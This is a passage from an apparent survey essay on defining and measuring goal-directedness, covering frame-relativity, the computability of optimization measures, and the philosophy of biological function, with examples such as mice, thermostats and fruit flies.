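Orseau and colleagues point out that with Solomonoff's prior, the observer's initial bias quickly vanishes as evidence comes in. This is true of predictions, but not always of the verdict on whether a system is an agent or a device. Suppose a rule with a prior weight of 2^−20 and a goal with a prior weight of 2^−10 both predict a system perfectly. Once observation has ruled out every other hypothesis, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of an agent. An observer who started with the two weights swapped would stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of a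 device. Still, if both observers write down their priors, each can check the other's arithmetic, so their verdicts depend on stated priors and are not mere opinions.

### An argument that all agency is relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame. They start from an account by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they present as four conditions, and argue that each one depends on a choice:

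- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can count as part of them or as part of their surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning algorithm around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and its optimal policy may differ between the two.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall isn't the source of its own fall when a wrecking ball hits it. To draw this distinction in a causal model, somebody has to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues themselves describe the discovery of agents as "relative to a frame".
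- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple ones.
- **Adaptation.** Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to.

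Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame because it combines four conditions that are each relative to a frame. This doesn't automatically follow, because conditions that each hold in some frame may never hold together. Whether a church is to the left of a shop depends on where we stand, and so does whether the shop is to the left of the church, but there is nowhere from which both are true. The conclusion holds for a system only if it meets all four conditions in at least one frame. Many systems probably do, since the choices that settle the four conditions are largely separate. But a rock that does the same thing whatever happens to it seems to fail in every frame, because it has no changes in behaviour that anyone could count as adaptation. Abel and colleagues make their claims only about "many" or "nearly all" systems, which leaves room for such cases.

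They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that somebody has to make them. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but mention predictive power as a candidate. If a principle like that works, the choice isn't arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

The comparison with velocity is also imperfect, because choosing a frame for goal-directedness is more like deciding what to measure than like changing units. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert 5 km/h into 105 km/h, but there is no such rule for MEG. Suppose we record the perfect mouse's direction as one of 360 headings instead of left or right. If all 180 headings on the correct side lead to the cheese, its score is still 0.69 nats. If only one heading does, its score is 5.9 nats. We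 can't work out the new score from the original one, because the left-right description doesn't include how many headings lead to the cheese.

### Whether full knowledge makes optimizers vanish

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to measuring optimization against a prior, because the more we know about how a system works, the less its results surprise us. By that measure, an optimization algorithm would seem to stop being an optimizer once its programmer knows where it will end up. Baker concluded that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer", and compared the measure to an account of atoms that covers only how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world.

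Alex Altair answered that the prior is meant to leave the optimizer out. The measure is how surprising a result would be if nothing were optimizing, which people can still work out when they know that something is. Learning about an optimizer makes its results less surprising but doesn't make it less of an optimizer. Another commenter wasn't satisfied with Altair's comparison between optimization power and length, because length seems to be a property of the world, while this measure seems to be a property of our model of the world.

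A further reply was that knowledge doesn't always shrink the score. Suppose we give an untidy room a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a robot's help. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits, and becoming more certain that the room would have stayed untidy raises the score. Anyone who distrusts imaginary alternatives can instead run a controlled experiment, setting up the same mess twice and leaving the robot out once.

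This is a good answer to Baker, but full knowledge causes a different problem. In a deterministic world, someone who knew every detail of the room would put the probability of it becoming tidy without the robot at either 0 or 1, so tidying it would score either infinity or zero. To get 1 in 2,048, we have to ignore some of the details, for instance by counting what share of messy rooms become tidy without a robot. That share is a fact about rooms, not about our ignorance. But somebody has to decide which rooms to count, and hotel rooms would give a very different answer from student bedrooms, so the default distribution is relative to a frame.

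Another commenter argued that some choice of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a list contains a million outcomes. The laws of physics continue to hold in the first, and each of the others breaks them in a different way. If we rank the first outcome highest and weight all of them equally, anything scores about 20 bits just because physics continues as normal. The commenter expected that any measure presented as needing no prior would turn out to contain a hidden one.

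One participant tried to avoid dependence on the observer by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. The suggestion responded to the worry that, if entropy only reflects our uncertainty, it would seem that ice cubes melt because we become less sure of their state. An ice cube has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about either. A system might therefore count as objectively optimized when its complexity falls, though the participant was still working through the mathematics.

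This would remove the observer's knowledge from the measure, apart from the choice of programming language. But it would measure order rather than the pursuit of a goal. A puddle that freezes overnight becomes simpler without pursuing anything, while a card-shuffling machine does its job by making the sequence of the cards more complex.

### Patterns that only some observers can use

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) separates whether a pattern exists from whether anyone can see it. The article shows six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A single program made all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, with more random noise in some pictures than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

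If a quarter of the dots are wrong, stating the pattern and listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits, fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot, so the pattern is real. If half are wrong, the list of exceptions alone takes about 900 bits, so there is no pattern. Labelling the pictures A to F would not count as a shorter description, because naming every possible picture of 900 dots would require names 900 bits long. The same reasoning excludes the trivial utility functions in Shah's construction, which in effect name a policy.

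Observers differ in which patterns they can use. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while novices find both equally hard to remember. The pattern in the real position is there even though the novice can't use it. Dennett also imagines two people who bet on what comes next in a series. One uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can get rich, but Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see. This is a strong argument against treating goals as a matter of opinion, because a person who ascribes the wrong goals and bets on them will lose money.

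A system might still have more than one correct set of goals. Dennett thinks two interpretations of a person could be equally reliable in the long run and still disagree about what she will do on some momentous occasion. No deeper fact would show which one described her real beliefs, and the choice between them would be "up to the observer". Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this account is committed to realism, and suggests a stricter criterion, on which a physical system has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that maps the system onto it. That would presumably exclude interpretations that supply most of the pattern themselves, such as an elaborate code for reading a game of chess into the molecules of a wall.

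Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that several interpretations can be equally valid, but they conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. That seems right, but a relation can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock, for example, depends on both objects but isn't a matter of opinion. Their argument does count against treating a score as the amount of goal-directedness a system has independently of any framework. They are open to using such measures as tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

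Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence without first assuming a goal. This shows behaviour in context, but someone has to design the simulation and decide what counts as persistence, so the method still needs a frame.

### Interventions and internal tests

Another approach is to take some of the choices from the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, so that the network's own representations could replace the researcher's list of target variables. Arghal and colleagues (2026) did something similar when they compared a language model's moves with its own map of the grid, which they had decoded from its activations.

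They also changed the grid itself, for instance by offering the model two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key. Measuring only how often the model reached the goal wouldn't have revealed its tendency to go for the key, and the researchers found this tendency only because they thought to add one.

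*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal. A thermostat's dial, for example, stores such information, since turning it changes the temperature at which the room settles. Rajcic and Søgaard give a reason to doubt that examining a system's internals will always be enough to identify its goal. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Examining the mouse might reveal a search for yellow things, but whether that is a search for cheese depends on what else in its world is yellow.

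Lassiter and Bent describe a test that Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026, drawing on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It assesses whether an AI system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it, and whether its actions stay consistent over a conversation. Scores for purpose run from 0, for a purely reactive system with no representation of a goal, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed agency across contexts. The evaluators still have to decide which attempts at redirection a system should resist. An assistant that drops a task when its user changes their mind has kept its goal if that goal was to do what the user wants, even though it may look easy to redirect.

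## Whether the measures can be computed

Each definition has an answer once we choose the variables, priors or disturbances, but finding it can be slow or impossible. A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any accuracy we choose, and uncomputable otherwise. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. If the program stops, running it will eventually show that, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method works for every program. If a reliable checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

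Other quantities are computable but intractable, meaning the calculation would take far too long. Trying every combination of 100 on-off switches, at a billion combinations a second, would take about 40 trillion years. A calculation is practical if someone has enough time and computing power to run it. All five definitions are practical for some small systems. The table ranks them roughly by how hard they become to compute, starting with the easiest.

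| Definition | Small example | Larger systems | Most general form |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | Quick | Intractable when states have many parts | Computable for a known utility function |
| Causal definition | 192 interventions for the mouse on ice | About 2.2 × 10^13 for forty variables | Computable, given exact probabilities |
| Optimization power | A count and a logarithm | Hard unless the good outcomes are easy to count | Uncomputable if the outcomes are programs |
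| Agents and devices | Quick with four goals and a small map | Requires solving a decision problem for each goal | Uncomputable with a universal prior |
| Flint's optimizing system | Follow each starting state | 2^100 states for 100 bits of memory | Undecidable |

### Tables that grow too large

Each round of soft value iteration calculates a value for every action in every state at every step, and the search for the best *β* repeats this until the score stops improving. A grid of 40 squares with four moves needs only 160 values per step. If the best *β* is infinite, the search never reaches it, but the score soon gets close to its true value. For the perfect mouse, the score is 0.57 nats when *β* is 1 and 0.691 when *β* is 3, and the true value is 0.693.

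Computation becomes difficult when a state has many parts. A camera image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 2^10,000 possible values, too many for any computer to store in a table. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the values instead, for example by random sampling, and leave it to larger experiments to find out how serious the problem is.

When the utility function is unknown, computing MEG also requires searching for one. Trying ten possible utilities for each of 40 squares would mean testing 10^40 functions. A neural network avoids testing them all but gives only a lower bound on MEG. A lower bound can't show that a system is not goal-directed, because a low score may only mean that the search failed.

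The causal definition needs experiments as well as calculations. To find out what affects a variable, the leave-one-out procedure of Kenton and colleagues sets all the other variables to every possible combination of values. With *n* two-valued variables, this takes *n* × 2^(*n*−1) interventions. The mouse-on-ice example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so it needs 6 × 2^5, or 192. A graph with twenty of each needs 40 × 2^39, or about 2.2 × 10^13, which would take about 700,000 years at one intervention a second.

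The procedure can stop testing a pair of variables once it finds an effect, so it has to try every combination only where there is no arrow. But slipperiness has more than two possible values. If each of the mouse's three mechanisms had ten settings, the count would rise from 192 to 14,400, not counting the tests for terminal edges. Each intervention also takes many trials, because the procedure compares probabilities. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 50% chance from a 51% chance takes roughly 40,000 trials at each setting. No finite number of trials can prove that two probabilities are exactly equal, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a mechanism with complete precision would take infinitely many games.

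Kenton and colleagues also point out that faster procedures exist, though these usually require stronger assumptions, so the exponential complexity comes from this procedure rather than the definition. The requirement that the system be able to learn about each change is harder to avoid. An experimenter can tell a person that the cheese has moved. If the system is a training process, each change means training a new network, and ten two-valued features of the environment have 1,024 combinations. Kenton and colleagues see the most promise where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

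### Outcomes nobody can count

Optimization power takes only a sum and a logarithm to compute if we know each outcome's default probability and how the outcomes rank. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that producing a ten-million-bit sound file of a nice song is harder than producing ten million identical bits. If all outputs are equally likely, success at producing identical bits scores 9,999,999 bits, because only two outputs qualify. The song's score is much harder to calculate, because nobody can count the files that qualify.

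We could estimate a weak optimizer's score by generating outcomes at random and seeing how often they are good enough. This fails for strong optimizers because it takes too many attempts. A score of 20 bits takes about a million attempts per success, and a score of 40 bits takes about a trillion. Yudkowsky's post notes that most optimization goes well beyond this, since a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would be far too few to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

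Another reader objected that the set of possible outcomes is often unbounded, and that enlarging it may not make the problem any harder. Suppose somebody finds a short program that prints the human genome, and we rank such programs by length. Counting all programs of up to 10 gigabytes instead of 1 raises the score by 72 billion bits, although every added program is worse. Someone in the same discussion suggested using Solomonoff's prior, which gives longer programs less weight and keeps the total finite. But to calculate the score, we would need to know which of the shorter programs also print the genome, and some of them may run forever, which brings back the halting problem.

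### A universal prior and a small map

The Bayesian test with Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable for the same reason. To calculate *D*, the average probability that the devices give to the system's actions, we need to know what every program outputs. Running more programs for longer gives an estimate that rises towards *D*, but we never know how far below *D* it still is. The same is true of *G*, the average for the agents. The test's result is *G* / (*D* + *G*), which rises with *G* and falls with *D*, so further computation can move the estimated result either way, and the observer never reaches a point where it is safe to stop.

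The computational problem is worse for goals. Orseau and colleagues note that applying the same prior to goals would amount to running AIXI in reverse. AIXI is a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions across all computable environments, so this version of the test would require working out what such an agent would do for every goal. A speed prior for the devices makes that side of the test computable, though it may still take a lot of computation.

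The test is easy to run with four goals and a small map. Once the observer has solved the decision problem for each goal, the number of updates is proportional to the number of goals times the number of steps, so a path of 100 steps takes about 400 updates. If the agent can change goals, Orseau and colleagues try 50 error rates instead of using a single formula, which raises the number to about 20,000.

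For harder tasks, the obstacle is solving the decision problem. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and nobody can calculate the best move in all of them. Nobody could therefore run the exact test on a go network, though Orseau and colleagues give one as an example of an agent. An observer could compare the network's moves with those of a stronger program instead, but the result would then depend partly on that program.

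### Whether a state belongs to a basin

The definition in *The ground of optimization* requires a broad basin, so we have to know which starting states lead to the target. If a system has finitely many states and no randomness, we can in principle find out by following it from each starting state until it reaches the target or repeats a state, though this is intractable for large systems. If it has infinitely many states, there may be no method.

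Graça and Zhong (2023), in *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems*, prove that there is a smooth, computable system of differential equations with a computable resting point that attracts everything near it, but with an uncomputable basin of attraction. The basin stays uncomputable after any sufficiently small change to the equations. The idea of the proof is to hide a computer in the system:

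1. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with an endless tape, and write its situation as three whole numbers. If the tape reads 1, 2, 3, 4 and the machine is reading the 3 in its internal state 5, the numbers are 43, 12 and 5. The first holds the current symbol and those to its right, in reverse order, and the second holds the symbols to the left.
2. Each step of the machine turns one set of three numbers into another. Extend this rule to all points in three-dimensional space, so that it pulls nearby points towards the machine's path. The situation in which the machine has halted never changes, so it becomes an attracting resting point.
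3. A starting point that represents the machine now lies in the basin exactly when the machine eventually halts. If it does halt, every point within 1/8 of the start lies in the basin too.
4. If we could compute the basin, we could calculate the distance from the start to the nearest point outside it. That distance is 0 if the machine never halts and at least 1/8 if it does, so even a rough calculation would solve the halting problem.

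Seven differential equations then imitate these steps in continuous time. Small changes to the equations make no difference because the pull towards the machine's path corrects the errors at every step. Graça and Zhong had already constructed an uncomputable basin in *An analytic system with a computable hyperbolic sink* (2014), but they did not show that it survives such changes.

This robustness is too limited for a physical system. Representing thirty symbols to the right of the machine takes a number of around 10^30, and the proof allows an error of only about 1/8 however large the number is, which is more precision than any real quantity has. Graça and Zhong also prove that basins are computable on a bounded region of the plane, as long as small changes to the equations don't alter the overall pattern of motion. An arbitrarily small change to its equations is enough to make any system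 on such a region meet this condition. The result normally applies to a ball rolling with friction along a one-dimensional valley, because two numbers, its position and velocity, describe its state.

Similar results hold for cellular automata, the family that includes the Game of Life. They don't require precise quantities, but they do require an infinite grid. *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (Di Lena and Margara, 2009) cites a theorem by the mathematician Jarkko Kari that no algorithm can determine from an automaton's rule whether every starting pattern ends up as the same pattern. An automaton for which this is true has, in Flint's terms, a basin containing every state and a target containing only one, so it is about as clear an optimizing system as there could be.

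It is also undecidable whether an automaton settles into its final set of patterns within some fixed number of steps. Suppose an algorithm could determine this. If the answer were no, the patterns could not all end up as one. If it were yes, we could apply the rule until the set of possible patterns stopped shrinking, then check whether only one was left. This procedure would answer Kari's question, which no algorithm can do.

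Kari later proved that every nontrivial property of the final set is undecidable. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) finds one exception. For automata restricted to two symbols, an algorithm can determine whether the final set contains every pattern. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) proves that Kari's original question remains undecidable even if we disregard untypical starting patterns.

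These theorems rule out a single method that works for every system, but they don't rule out showing that a particular thermostat keeps a particular room comfortable.

### Two mice that watch each other

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that causal models become intractable once several agents interact. In their example, two mice can smell some cheese and see each other's decisions, and they move simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the graph contains a loop, and its probabilities no longer split into one factor per variable. A game theorist would look for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own policy, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Taking one mouse's point of view means modelling its beliefs about the other mouse's beliefs about it, and so on, though people seem to stop after two or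 three levels.

Part of the problem comes from how they draw the graph. Mice that move at the same moment can react only to each other's earlier moves, so giving every move its own variable removes the loop. A loop does remain between the policies, because the best policy for one mouse depends on the other's. But Kenton and colleagues allow loops between mechanisms, and their leave-one-out procedure still finds the right arrows. The experimenter changes something and watches what the mice do, without having to calculate an equilibrium. (The correctness theorem does assume that the mice find one.)

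With MEG, we can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment, but this still takes more computation because each state has to include every mouse's position. On a grid of 40 squares, two mice have 1,600 combinations of positions, and ten mice have about 10^16.

An unlimited computer would overcome all these computational obstacles, so they are objections to the methods and not to the concept. But it still couldn't always predict behaviour from goals alone. Suppose there is one piece of cheese on each side and each mouse wants a piece to itself. There are two equilibria in which the mice go to different sides, so knowing what a mouse wants doesn't tell us which side it will choose. We would also need to know what it expects the other mouse to do. This doesn't show that the mice lack goals, since the same problem arises when two people with somewhere to go try to pass each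 other in a corridor.

### Uncomputable ideals

Mathematicians often use uncomputable quantities, such as Kolmogorov complexity. A more familiar example is the derivative, or slope, of a function. *Robustness of non-computability* (Graça and Zhong, 2021) cites a theorem that a computable function on an interval can have a continuous but uncomputable derivative. Knowing a function's height very accurately doesn't determine its slope, because a ripple a billionth of a unit high and a trillionth wide has a slope of about 1,000. Mathematicians still use derivatives because the definition is clear and the rules of calculus give the answer for the functions engineers usually work with.

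Uncomputability isn't an objection by itself, and it matters less than whether a definition can be approximated well for the systems people care about. Good approximations often exist for Flint's definition, since engineers can work out basins of attraction for thermostats and valleys. The Bayesian test with a universal prior fares worse, because its approximations give no indication of how wrong they are.

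Uncomputability is also a more serious problem for stance-relative definitions than for observer-independent ones. An observer-independent definition can be correct even if nobody can apply it, because a basin exists whether or not anyone can map it. Under a stance-relative definition, we ascribe a goal to a system because doing so helps somebody predict what the system will do, and a prediction that nobody can calculate doesn't help. The problem is less serious on Dennett's view, because he counts a pattern as real even if nobody can find the shorter description. But a developer deciding whether to release an AI system needs at least a reliable bound before the release date, so an intractable test is no more useful to them than an uncomputable one.

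## Biological function: two accounts that came to coexist

Philosophers of biology have had a similar disagreement about what a function is. A trait's function is what it is for. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, and nearly everyone agrees that only the pumping is its function. Philosophers have explained this in two ways, and many now accept both.

### Why the heart is there, and what it contributes

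Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973) gave the etiological account, which explains a thing's function by how the thing came to be there. In Wright's formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and if Z is a result of X's being there. Biologists often reason this way. In an example from Garson, they explain why zebras have stripes by saying that stripes deter biting flies. An effect can't normally explain its own cause, but natural selection resolves the puzzle. Stripes deterred flies from earlier zebras, which helped those zebras leave striped descendants.

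Wright's formula assigns functions to things that have none. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapts a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. Without the larger rock on top of it, the small one would wash away. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, so the formula counts this as its function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a definition that excludes such cases by requiring ancestry. A thing's "proper function" is roughly what earlier members of its line did that explains why copies of them still exist, and the small rock isn't a copy of anything. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, similarly identifies a trait's function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

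Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the dispositional account, in which functions explain how a system does something, not why its parts are there. A worker's function on an assembly line is the ability we cite to explain how the line makes its product. The heart's function is to pump because its ability to pump helps explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste.

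Cummins thought that the etiological explanation rested on a misunderstanding of evolution. He argued that an animal has a heart because its genes specify one, and that selection can't change those genes but can only remove the animals that carry them. Millikan replies in *Biofunctions* that nothing has a single cause. If pumping kept an ancestor alive, it helps explain why that ancestor's descendants exist, and so why their hearts do. The reply seems right, but it isn't an objection to Cummins's own definition.

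### A sound, a failure and a duplicate

The etiological account doesn't count thumping as a function of the heart, because thumping isn't what kept our ancestors alive. Cummins's account has more trouble excluding it. We could explain the noise of the whole circulatory system by the sounds of its parts, including the heart's throb, and the heart's function would then be to thump. Cummins answers that talk of functions is useful only when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the ability they explain, or different in kind, so that the explanation depends mostly on how the parts are organized. In this case the sounds just add up. But Cummins admits that the difference is one of degree.

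A diseased heart that can't pump also favours the etiological account. On that account, its function is still to pump, because that is what its ancestors did. Cummins requires a part to be capable of performing its function, so on his account this heart doesn't have that function. Godfrey-Smith thinks Cummins can still call it defective, because it can't do what other hearts do. But then we need to know what makes it a heart. Millikan argues that resemblance isn't enough, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar isn't an oar. We also can't always rely on what typical members of a category achieve, because most mating displays might fail to attract a mate.

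Suppose drifting molecules came together by chance as an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate's heart pumps, so it has the usual function on Cummins's account. It has none on Millikan's, because it isn't a copy of an earlier heart in the required sense and selection played no part in producing it. Many people find this absurd. Millikan compares the duplicate's heart to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold without being gold. Nothing so complex has ever arisen without the right history, so in her view a thing's present abilities are a reliable sign that it has a purpose, but they don't give it that purpose.

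This reply treats the definition as a scientific theory, like the theory that water is H₂O, which imaginary cases can't refute. Neander defends the etiological account without giving up conceptual analysis, the attempt to state what people mean by a word. Anyone who tests a definition of goal-directedness on invented mice and thermostats faces the same choice. Such examples count against a definition meant to capture ordinary usage, but much less against one meant to pick out something useful to science.

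### The settlement and its critics

Godfrey-Smith argues that both accounts are correct because they answer different questions. Suppose a biologist says that the function of myelin, the sheath around some nerve fibres, is to let signals travel efficiently over long distances. The biologist may be explaining why nerve fibres have myelin, or how the brain carries out some complex task. The two functions can also conflict. A mutated stretch of DNA may have a function in Cummins's sense because it helps explain how a tumour grows, while failing at its etiological function of regulating cell division. Godfrey-Smith sees no strong reason to use the same word for both, but doubts that biologists will change their usage. Allen and Bekoff, a philosopher and an ethologist who had earlier left the two notions unreconciled, also came to accept both.

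Philip Kitcher wanted to unify the two notions through design, whether by people or by natural selection. Suppose a screw falls into a machine and makes a connection that the designer had overlooked. Nobody put it there, but it helps a designed system meet a demand, so Kitcher says making the connection is its function.

Godfrey-Smith replies with an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Heat makes fruit flies develop faster and grow into smaller adults, which seems to be an unavoidable result of their chemistry. Larger flies resist drying out better. In a Middle Eastern population, hot places are humid and cooler places are dry, so the flies grow large where size helps them. Around Puerto Rico, hot places are dry, so the same chemistry makes flies small where they need to be large. Kitcher's view seems to give the chemistry a function in the Middle Eastern flies, even though they benefit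 only by luck. This is a good objection to using design as the common element, because it shows how easily a lucky benefit can be mistaken for a designed one.

Other critics accept several notions of function but divide them differently. Garson argues that researchers within a single discipline use more than one notion, so he rejects the view that evolutionary biology uses selection and neuroscience uses Cummins's notion. Selection also happens within a lifetime, as some connections between brain cells survive and others disappear. A neuroscientist can therefore give an etiological function to the brain structures behind reading, even though reading is too recent for evolution to have shaped them. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, denies that Cummins's original notion is the one that explains how bodies work. She argues that physiologists also rely on a notion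 of normal function, which can matter to their explanations even if past selection determines what is normal.

### The missing mouse and the marble in a bowl

Dispositional accounts of goal-directedness are older than this debate. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system uses its distance from a goal to correct its course, as a homing torpedo does. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) illustrate Wiener's version with a feverish body that sweats and widens the blood vessels near its skin until it cools.

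Gerd Sommerhoff held that a goal-directed system's action must match its circumstances over a range of conditions, and that the match must arise because both depend on the same earlier event. When a gunner tracks an aircraft, for example, the aircraft's earlier course determines both where it will be and where the gunner aims. Richard Braithwaite emphasized plasticity, the ability to reach a goal by different routes in different conditions. Ernest Nagel required both plasticity and persistence in keeping to the goal.

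One objection to the feedback account was that the goal object may not exist. A cat may wait at a mousehole with no mouse in it, so nothing sends the signals that are supposed to guide it. Flint's definition avoids part of this problem because its target is a set of states, not an object. But if there is no mouse anywhere, nothing the cat does will lead to a caught mouse, so its situation lies outside the basin of attraction. Flint could reply that adding a mouse would bring the system back into the basin. That reply doesn't help with somebody trying to build a perpetual motion machine, because no state leads to success and so there is no basin.

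MEG has the same difficulty with the hungry mouse in an empty grid. Biehl and Virgo's account of machines that solve decision problems avoids this difficulty because it allows a system to have false beliefs about the world.

The other famous objection is that if restoring an equilibrium is enough for goal-directedness, then a marble in a bowl is goal-directed, because it rolls back to the bottom whenever somebody pushes it. Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the disturbance and the response to be independent of each other. A person whose sweat glands have failed can be hot without sweating, but a marble can't be partway up the side of a bowl without gravity pulling it down. The distinction is hard to maintain, because in a healthy body, heat causes sweating about as reliably as the slope causes the marble to roll.

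Flint accepts the ball in the valley as a weak optimizing system, so the marble doesn't refute his definition. His scale of duality also partly serves the purpose of Nagel's requirement. We can unplug a thermostat and leave the room as it was, but we can't remove whatever returns the marble to the bottom without changing the bowl or gravity.

Millikan has a more damaging objection to dispositional accounts. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not underwater or just after swallowing cyanide, so any list of its dispositions assumes normal conditions. Millikan concludes that we have to look at the conditions in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them survive. Average conditions won't work, because if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, space would become the average condition, and the remaining mouse's main disposition there would be to explode. The best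 conditions for survival won't work either, because those would include having no cats around.

This affects which disturbances a basin of attraction should be wide enough to absorb. Flint could describe the whole basin without choosing among them. That would be accurate, but we still wouldn't know whether a system that fails underwater is robust enough to count. We can answer this for a thermostat by checking its specification, but the specification records what its designers wanted.

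### Systems whose goal is to keep existing

The organizational view tries to explain purpose without appealing to history, while still allowing for failure. Its supporters hold that a system's basic goal is its own continued existence. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the rest of the body alive, and the rest of the body keeps the heart alive. Pumping therefore helps explain both how the body works and why the heart is still there. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio et al., 2009) observes that the dispositional tradition had dropped the second explanation.

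The table compares the three accounts. Its last case comes from Cummins, who used it to argue against an older theory that functions are contributions to health and survival.

| Case | Etiological | Cummins | Organizational |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart's sound | Not a function | Not normally, but a matter of degree | Not a function |
| A heart that can't pump | Still for pumping | Not for pumping | Still for pumping, as long as the body survives |
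| The heart of an instant duplicate | No function | For pumping | For pumping |
| The sex organs of salmon that die after breeding | For reproduction | For reproduction | Hard to explain |

The organizational view handles the first three cases well but has trouble with the salmon, because breeding doesn't keep a salmon alive. A supporter could say that the self-maintaining system is the whole series of generations. That may work, but it makes function depend again on much of the history that the view was meant to avoid.

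Recent versions add conditions to separate living things from flames and whirlpools, which also help to sustain themselves. *A Matter of Time* defines goal-directedness as activity biased towards keeping the system viable. An agent must also anticipate what may happen and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend the view from bodies to behaviour. A habit strengthens itself with use, and a network of habits can depend on each of its members. Goal-directed behaviour has to start in relation to a goal, adjust when something interferes, and end appropriately, which can mean giving up. Under Flint's definition, a system that abandons its target has failed to reach it, even if giving up was sensible.

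Of the five test systems, only the tree clearly satisfies the organizational view. The thermostat's standard of success comes from its users, and the go network's weights stay in storage whether it wins or loses. The view may capture something important about life, but it is a poor guide to which AI systems are dangerous, because a system could steer the world very competently without maintaining itself.

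### Accidental networks and lucky flies

The causal definition of Kenton and colleagues becomes partly etiological once we include the process that created a system. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce the same weights as a trained go network. The two networks play identically, so Flint's definition, the Bayesian test and MEG can't distinguish them. Under the causal definition, the trained network and its training form an agent, because training on a different game would have produced different weights. The random number generator would have produced the same weights whatever the game, so the accidental copy isn't part of an agent. This result matches Millikan's view of the duplicate person, while the result under Flint's definition matches Cummins's view.

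The definitions disagree about failures in the same way. If a factory reverses a thermostat's wires by mistake, the device's target is an extreme temperature under Flint's definition. Under an etiological account, the device would be a thermostat that has failed to keep the room comfortable.

The fruit flies provide a natural version of the causal experiment. Being small in hot places is harmless in the Middle East but harmful in Puerto Rico, yet the flies respond to heat the same way in both. Evolution hasn't adjusted this response to its consequences, so by the causal definition, as in Godfrey-Smith's view, the Middle Eastern flies are only lucky.

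But the parallel doesn't hold for systems that can adapt by themselves. An accidental duplicate of a living mouse could learn that the cheese had moved, so Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent from the start, but Millikan would say that none of its behaviour had a purpose. An etiological account depends on what a thing's ancestors actually did. The causal definition always depends on what would happen if the consequences of the system's behaviour changed, and history matters only when the system itself can't respond.

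Functions also usually belong to parts or tools, while goals belong to whole systems. A can opener has a function but doesn't pursue anything. *Rethinking Biological Functions* notes that being goal-directed seems neither necessary nor sufficient for having parts with functions. It also describes a newer account in which a trait's function is the regular contribution that traits of its type make to an organism's goals. If that account is right, we can't use the theory of function to explain what a goal is, because the theory already assumes goals. In the same exchange, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi defend the selection account in *Selection is Inescapable*.

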